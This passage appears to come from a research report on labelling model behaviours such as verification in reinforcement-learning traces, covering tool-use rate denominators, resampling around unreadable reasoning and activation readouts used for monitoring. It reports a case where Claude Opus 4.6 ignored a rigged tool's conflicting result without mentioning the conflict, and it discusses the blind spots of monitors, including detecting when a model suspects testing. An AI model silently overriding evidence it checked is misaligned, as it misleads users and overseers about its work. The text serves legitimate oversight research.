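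The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. *PRIOR* (2026) compares samples from the start of reinforcement learning with samples from after 32 updates, and measures how often the model gave its code suitable inputs and used the result correctly. These rates cover only attempts that used a tool, and the paper notes that they don't measure how often the model answered directly when a tool would have helped. Suppose 600 of 1,000 early attempts run code and 300 of those contain a check, while 200 of 1,000 later attempts run code and 150 of those contain one. The rate among attempts with code rises from 50% to 75%, but the number of attempts with a check falls from 300 to 150.

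Logs can also fail because their format breaks down. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that small models can start to confuse the special tokens that mark a tool call, while keeping some ability to use tools. If a program can't parse an attempt's tool calls, the attempt should be labeled "cannot tell", and the results for each checkpoint should include the share of such attempts.

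Finally, a model can run a check and ignore the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model ran the tool, reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In a log, the calculation would look like verification, though the tool's result did not determine the answer.

### Resampling around an unreadable passage

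Researchers can use resampling on a step they can't read, such as a line of shorthand. They have the model continue from before the step and from after it, and compare how often it reaches the same answer. If the probability of the final answer jumps from 40% to 90% across an unreadable passage, the passage affected the outcome, and the trace deserves a closer look before anyone labels it "absent".

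The method can't identify which behavior the passage contains. A jump could come from a check, a new idea or the first statement of the answer. A passage without a jump may still contain a check that confirmed the answer the model was already going to give. The amount of sampling also limits the method's use, since 50 continuations on each side of a passage mean 100 new responses. The method also requires restarting the model in the middle of a trace, which outsiders often can't do with commercial models.

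A team with a limited budget might spend more of it on traces with correct answers, where Du and colleagues found that the wording is least useful for telling which steps mattered.

### Readouts of internal activity

While a model reads and writes, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can extract information from activations in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente et al.) describes an activation in free-form text, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the original numbers.

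These descriptions helped explain one case of unexpected language switching. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, as if the user were really a speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data for a cause and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A researcher who saw only the checkpoints could have mistaken this data error for an effect of reinforcement learning.

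The descriptions are much less dependable as labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. These results cover only claims about the text, which people can check. A description such as "the model doubts its result" is about the model's reasoning, and nobody has a known correct answer to compare it with. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) offers a standard way to measure invented details, so researchers can at least compare one readout with another.

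A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful label either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Similarly, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an activation oracle can fail to report a concept that a probe detects in the same activation. If an oracle doesn't mention checking, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* also finds that some oracles' written confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

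According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method also takes too much compute to be practical for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 200 tokens per activation, reading all of a 10,000-token trace would take 2 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced the compute in one experiment by reading 50 random tokens per transcript and flagging the transcript if any description suggested that the model suspected it was being tested. If a labeler looked for verification this way, it could easily miss a check that takes up one short sentence.

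A probe is the most promising readout for behavior labels because it takes little enough compute to run on every token. A team could train one on English passages that people have labeled as checks or non-checks, then test it on Chinese passages that bilingual readers have labeled. Good results would give the team some reason to try the probe on private shorthand, though shorthand may differ from English in ways that Chinese doesn't. The team would also have to repeat the test at each checkpoint, because training changes the activations along with the wording.
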